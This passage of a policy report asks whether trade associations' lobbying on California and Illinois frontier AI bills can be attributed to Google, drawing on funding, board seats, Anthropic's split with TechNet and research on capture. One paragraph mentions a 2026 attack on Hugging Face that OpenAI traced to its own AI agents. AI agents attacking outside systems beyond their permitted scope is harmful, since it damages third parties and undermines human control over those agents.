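By then other companies were openly promoting SB 53 as a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, and OpenAI cited the effort to create a national standard, according to Capitol News Illinois. After Pritzker signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's client alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework". The American Innovators Network opposed the audits, but its director, Jeremy Kudon, told Illinois senators that the original principle had been for three states to follow "the same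 framework". MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* noted in autumn 2025 that Massachusetts had also introduced a frontier bill modeled on SB 53.

Some supporters of regulation distrusted this enthusiasm. One of Lapowsky's sources said SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that New York was about to turn it into a ceiling. Illinois legislators went beyond the industry's template by copying it and then adding the audits.

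Support from OpenAI and Anthropic left the associations more isolated than they had been on SB 1047. NetChoice's claim that the audits were impossible was harder to defend when two companies that would have to hire the auditors supported the bill. Startup groups also opposed it, though, and the two developers' support does not prove that audits will work well or that every developer can manage them as easily. Google was not isolated in the same way, since Meta and xAI had not answered NBC News either. But its silence left the associations as the most visible opponents among the groups it funds, while two of its main competitors got credit for supporting the law.

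### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed two related bills in September 2026. Gizmodo reports that SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a commission to write voluntary AI safety standards, and that AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a registry for checking the credentials of AI risk auditors. Neither counts as a frontier bill in this report, because the standards are voluntary and the registry covers auditors rather than developers.

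The two laws could supply much of what the associations said was missing in Illinois, including agreed standards and a way to identify competent auditors. CCIA and NetChoice might have welcomed them for that reason, but could equally have opposed them as preparation for mandatory audits in California, where the industry had got audits removed from SB 53 only a year earlier. Their letters on SB 315 do not show which position they took, and any amendments they or Google sought to the California bills are also unconfirmed.

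These are also the bills on which that summer's incidents with AI agents could have changed someone's mind. Pritzker signed SB 315 ten days before Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack, and the associations had finished writing to him a month before that. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents ("OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report", OpenAI, August 2026). When Newsom signed the California bills, OpenAI said it would push for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". It is unconfirmed whether Google or any of its associations changed a position on a state bill after the attack.

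## Can a trade association's position be attributed to Google?

An association's position is usually weak evidence of what Google wants, because associations have opposed frontier bills that some of their own members favored. The evidence is stronger when Google helps run the association and has said something similar in its own name. Even then, the association's position may show whether Google supported or opposed a bill, but not what changes Google would have accepted.

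### The argument for attribution

People who attribute an association's letter to Google usually rely on an argument like this:

- Alphabet funds the association.
- Funding brings influence over the association's positions.
- Google knew about the position and did not dissent.
- Therefore, the position is evidence of what Google wants.

A trade association's position is stronger evidence of Google's position if the association would rarely take it against Google's wishes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Larkspur AI, an invented developer, wants a bill vetoed. Larkspur helps fund the Western Software League, which would write a letter asking for a veto 90% of the time if Larkspur wanted one. If the League would also write 60% of the time when Larkspur did not want a veto, its letter raises the chance that Larkspur wants one only from 50% to 60%. But if Larkspur could usually stop letters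 it disliked, so that the League would write only 10% of the time when Larkspur did not want a veto, the letter raises the chance to 90%.

Nobody has figures like these for Google, but the example shows that we should look at whether Google can stop an association from taking a position Google dislikes.

### Does funding bring influence?

Google's payments are the best-documented part of the argument, but they prove little on their own. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the 2025 moratorium, while the National Conference of State Legislatures called it "a clear overreach" in a statement excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Both organizations are on Google's 2025 list. Google cannot have agreed with both, although it presumably has less say in an organization of legislatures than in one of businesses.

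The funding looks less evenly spread on SB 1047. Google's 2025 list includes six of the eight organizations that signed the joint veto request of 27 August 2024: NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Engine, R Street and TechFreedom. Google's money may have encouraged them to oppose the bill, or Google may fund groups that already dislike regulation. R Street, a free-market think tank, would probably have opposed SB 1047 regardless of who funded it.

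*The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018), a report by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, made a more specific case about Engine, which lobbies for startups. It claimed that Google had created and financed Engine, and that Engine campaigned for Google's priorities but stayed silent on antitrust and on startups' access to large technology companies' platforms. If that is accurate, the silence is better evidence of influence than the campaigning. Startups and Google could both want more visas for skilled workers, but a group run purely for startups would have had good reason to talk about antitrust. However, the report is several years older than the SB 1047 letter and does not show who decided that Engine would sign it.

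A member's share of an association's budget also affects whether the association's position can be attributed to that member. Obsolete reported that American Edge, a lobbying group with tens of millions of dollars from Meta, was buying advertisements in support of the moratorium. That campaign can reasonably be connected with Meta. There is no comparable figure for Google, so attribution depends more on its board seats at CCIA and TechNet. A seat lets Google object before a letter goes out, but one director among nine cannot normally decide an association's position alone.

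### How do associations settle their positions?

An association can settle a position in several ways, and each reveals something different about its members:

- **Board vote.** The directors decide by majority. A company with a seat can lose the vote, and outsiders may never learn how it voted.
- **Committee.** Companies with an interest in the subject work out the position together. On a frontier bill, a developer like Google would probably have more influence here than a bank or a retailer.
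- **Consensus.** The association acts only if no member objects strongly. The resulting letter is something every member could tolerate, though perhaps nobody's first choice.
- **Staff discretion.** The staff apply the association's general principles to each bill. Members may first see the letter after it has gone out.

An association can also combine these methods. It is unconfirmed which method CCIA, NetChoice or TechNet uses for state AI bills, whether a member can opt out of a letter, or whether any of them has published a rule about when it may speak for its members.

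Some of the associations' conduct suggests their staff have considerable discretion. Ronak Daylami testified for CalChamber in June 2024 before she had finished reviewing the latest amendments to SB 1047, so CalChamber's members can hardly have approved a detailed response to them. CTA's letter on SB 53 misdescribed how the bill measured computing power. A frontier developer's lawyers would probably have caught the mistake if CTA had asked them to check the letter.

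Google's statement that it respects the associations' "independence and agency" would be accurate under any of these methods except perhaps consensus. A company would also want to say this if an association had taken an embarrassing position on its behalf, so the statement does little to show whether an association's position can be attributed to Google.

### Anthropic and TechNet

Anthropic is the clearest example of a member disagreeing with its association on frontier bills. Lovely (2024) reported in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet while it was opposing SB 1047. At first, Anthropic and TechNet differed in degree, since Anthropic's position in July 2024 was "support if amended" and neither supported the bill as written.

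Anthropic's and TechNet's positions diverged after the August amendments. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". TechNet joined CalChamber's veto request 16 days later.

Anthropic did not fully endorse the bill. It told Newsom that it was unsure of its assessment and placed the amended text about halfway between the original bill and the version it had suggested. It worried about binding state requirements for auditors and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Like TechNet, it also disliked the customer checks for cloud providers. But Anthropic thought the burden of such provisions would probably be manageable if the state was judicious, while the coalition that TechNet joined called the checks "industry-killing". Two organizations can object to the same clause and still want opposite things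 from the governor.

The split was sharper on SB 53. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days before the Assembly committee listed TechNet as opposing it unless amended. Anthropic wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and TechNet wanted them to publish less. Anthropic also praised the bill for exempting smaller companies, while TechNet objected to basing duties on a developer's size. Obsolete named Anthropic as a TechNet member that June, but Anthropic's membership in September is unconfirmed.

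Anthropic and TechNet were closer on federal preemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed that the Senate Commerce Committee quoted. He objected that it would leave states unable to act, with no national policy as a backstop. TechNet's March request for a pause until national standards existed partly addresses his objections, though not the one about states being unable to act. According to Obsolete, Anthropic's own submission to the White House that spring did not mention preemption.

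It would have been incorrect to attribute TechNet's veto request to Anthropic, a company that the bill covered and that had studied it closely. The episode also suggests that TechNet does not need every member's agreement to take a position, unless Anthropic privately allowed a letter that contradicted its own. Transformer warned in 2024 that membership does not necessarily mean support for all of a group's positions. The same article reported that every major AI company was either lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to an organization that was.

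However, Anthropic's case shows only that TechNet would act against one member's view. TechNet might overrule a young company but avoid opposing Google, whose president of global affairs sits on its Executive Council. Whether Anthropic had a similar seat in 2024 is unconfirmed.

Google was also one of Anthropic's investors, and Lovely put the combined investment from Google and Amazon at $6 billion. Yet Anthropic was more favorable to SB 1047 than Google was. Investing in a company is different from paying dues to a trade association, but even a very large investment evidently did not align the two companies' positions on the bill.

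### What does a member's silence mean?

Anthropic publicly contradicted TechNet in August 2024 and was apparently still a member in June 2025. Since a member can publicly disagree with the association, Google's silence on SB 53 is some evidence that it did not strongly support the bill. The silence does not show whether Google mildly supported the bill, was indifferent to it, or privately opposed it.

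Google's silence is also less informative than Anthropic's would have been. Lovely described Anthropic as the most safety-oriented of the top AI companies, so supporting regulation suited its reputation. Google might have annoyed other members of its associations by supporting regulation, and for less benefit. It could have declared itself neutral, as a Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that Microsoft did on SB 1047. But Microsoft did not belong to TechNet, so it had no TechNet letter to contradict.

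Attributing a position to Google also assumes that Google knew about it. Google almost certainly knew that TechNet and CCIA opposed SB 1047, because it had followed the bill for months and had people in the leadership of both groups. It is less likely to have examined every letter from the hundreds of groups it pays. Google reviews its memberships annually, but describes that review as a check on whether groups have used its money for political expenditures, not on their policy positions.

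Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, a report on federal AI lobbying in 2025, found that companies and trade associations often hire the same lobbyists. A company that shares a lobbyist with an association would probably know what the association was asking for, but sharing a lobbyist doesn't show which client gave the instructions.

At least once, Google has publicly broken with a group it funded. In September 2014, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said on National Public Radio that paying the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which produces model bills, had been a mistake. Bloomberg reported that he said people who opposed the facts of climate change were "just literally lying", and that Google confirmed it would not renew its membership. According to a Guardian article excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2014), Schmidt said Google had joined ALEC for a campaign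 on an unrelated issue.

Before that, Google had said nothing when advocacy groups asked it to leave, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Google Stops Supporting Group Denying Climate Change*. ALEC also opposed net neutrality, which the Campaign for Accountability later listed among Google's policy priorities. Google had therefore been paying ALEC because it was useful for something else, despite disagreeing with it on climate and probably on net neutrality, so Google's silence did not mean that it agreed.

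Google's departure from ALEC also shows that it can leave a group over a single issue. This makes its continued membership of other groups only slightly stronger evidence of its own position, because campaigners had made ALEC embarrassing, while few people outside the industry pay attention to a letter about AI audits. Kurzius (2014) pointed out days after the departure that Google was still funding other organizations that questioned the science of global warming. It is unconfirmed whether Google has ever left an association, or publicly contradicted one, over a frontier AI bill.

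### Why do companies lobby together?

Bombardini and Trebbi (2012) found in *Competition and political organization* that companies in more competitive industries did more of their lobbying through trade associations, while those in concentrated industries, or with more distinctive products, lobbied more on their own.

In their November 2011 draft, Bombardini and Trebbi used federal lobbying reports on trade policy from 1999 to 2001. They matched 3,448 companies and associations to industries by hand and calculated the share of each industry's lobbying spending that came from individual companies. In most industries, either individual companies or associations accounted for over 90% of the spending. Companies did so in roughly 40% to 55% of industries, and associations in about 15% to 20%. In industries whose products were hard to substitute for one another, the underlying tendency to lobby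 alone was about 18 to 28 percentage points higher, but the observed share of spending by individual companies was only about 4 to 6 points higher.

Their explanation uses a model with two domestic companies, each facing a foreign rival that makes an identical product. A company can lobby for a tariff *t* on its own product, or join an association that lobbies for a tariff *T* on the whole industry. It can then charge its cost plus *T* plus *t*. If customers see the two domestic products as near substitutes, a company that raises its price alone will lose sales to the other, so it gains more from a tariff that raises both prices. If the products are very different, it does better with its own tariff. The drawback of joint lobbying is that each company would like the other to pay for it, so both contribute too little. When the products are similar enough, the benefit of raising prices together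 outweighs this drawback.

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so the finding on concentration suggests they would lobby mostly alone. But a state bill resembles the industry-wide tariff, since its thresholds apply to every developer and a company cannot easily get an exemption for itself. This fits survey evidence, cited by Bombardini and Trebbi, that companies lobby jointly mostly for general laws. They had found earlier that industries that lobbied through associations won more protection than those where companies lobbied alone, though they left open why. If the same is true of AI bills, Google has a good reason to pay associations even if it has nothing to hide.

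The research is less helpful on attribution. Both companies in the model want the tariff, so the association never has to overrule a member, whereas TechNet's members did not all want SB 1047 to fail. The data also show who paid for the lobbying, but not whether each member agreed with it.

### Research on industry influence over AI policy

Researchers studying AI policy have mostly asked whether industry captures regulation, not whether a trade association speaks for a particular member. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about which policy outcomes would count as capture and how industry might bring them about. They define capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare, and they accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy. By that definition, a critical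 letter from TechNet is not capture by itself, even if Google asked for it.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) took a broader approach, analyzing news articles about large international AI events and identifying 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is a good source for public claims and campaigns, but a poor one for who said what at an association's board meeting, unless someone leaks the discussion.

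*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, using language models to extract the sources each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses introduced less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, by overwhelming them with technical information.

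The paper does not cover state bills or private meetings, so Google or its associations could still have had a great deal of influence in Sacramento. It puts trade associations and businesses in separate categories, and so does not treat an association's comment as coming from its members. It also cites political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not establish capture. The same caution applies to associations, because Google and NetChoice could agree about a bill without either having persuaded the other.

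### Shared views, compromise or reputation?

An association's letter against a frontier AI bill has at least three possible explanations when Google has said less about the bill than the association has, or nothing.

Google and a trade association may take the same position simply because they want the same thing. This is the best explanation for what happened in March 2025, when Google and TechNet both asked the White House for national frontier standards in place of state laws. TechNet's position can safely be attributed to Google here because Google made a similar request itself, but for the same reason, TechNet's submission adds little to what was already known about Google. Attribution would be more useful on SB 53, about which Google said nothing, but it is also much less secure there.

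A trade association's letter may be a compromise among several companies that matches none of their views exactly. Obsolete cites a May 2025 Politico report that AI companies disagreed about how strong federal rules should be, and that some wanted no state regulation while others were comfortable with a little.

Compromise explains TechNet's position on SB 1047 less well. In the summer of 2024, Google, Meta and Anthropic stopped short of opposing the bill outright, and OpenAI came out against it in August. A compromise among these four would probably have been a request for amendments, but TechNet asked for a veto. Its other members may have pushed for the tougher position, or some of the four may have wanted a tougher position than they were willing to take publicly.

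A company may prefer to have an association make an unpopular argument to protect its own reputation. The Campaign for Accountability said that other industries had used associations partly for this purpose and that Google had done the same. Transformer cited polling that suggested 77% of Californians supported SB 1047, which would have given Google this motive. Obsolete reported that large technology companies often preferred to work through industry associations and other proxies.

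But Google opposed SB 1047 in its own name, which a company mainly concerned with hiding its opposition would not have done. The explanation fits SB 53 and the moratorium better because Google stayed quiet about both, though it would also have stayed quiet about SB 53 if it did not care much about the bill.

Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Explanation | What internal records would show | What outsiders might see |
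|---|---|---|
| Shared preferences | Google and the association reached similar positions before discussing them | Google makes the same specific requests when it speaks for itself |
| Compromise | Members asked for different things, and staff or a committee settled on something in between | The letter is vague on the points that divide the members |
| Reputation | Google asked the association to take a position that it did not want to state publicly | Google declines to comment while the association asks for more than Google ever has |

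Internal records would be far more useful, especially drafts with members' comments, board minutes and messages between Google and an association's staff. An association has little reason to release them, so they would most likely come from a former employee, a leak or a lawsuit.

Timing would be the next best evidence. If an association softened its position shortly after Google joined its board, or hardened it after Anthropic left, that would suggest the member had influenced the position. A single change would not prove much, because the bill might have been amended in the same month.

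A bill on which Google's interests differed from those of other members would also be a good test. If Google publicly supported a clause and CCIA still asked a governor to reject it, Google had either failed to persuade CCIA or not tried. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 are close to such a case, since CCIA opposed them while Google's federal plan included audits. But Google could have supported federally supervised audits and still agreed with CCIA about the Illinois bill.

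Google could settle much of this by publishing its associations' positions on frontier AI bills and marking the ones it disagrees with. It has partly done this on climate. LobbyMap found that Google gave more detail about some of its associations in its response to CDP, which collects companies' environmental disclosures, than on its own website.
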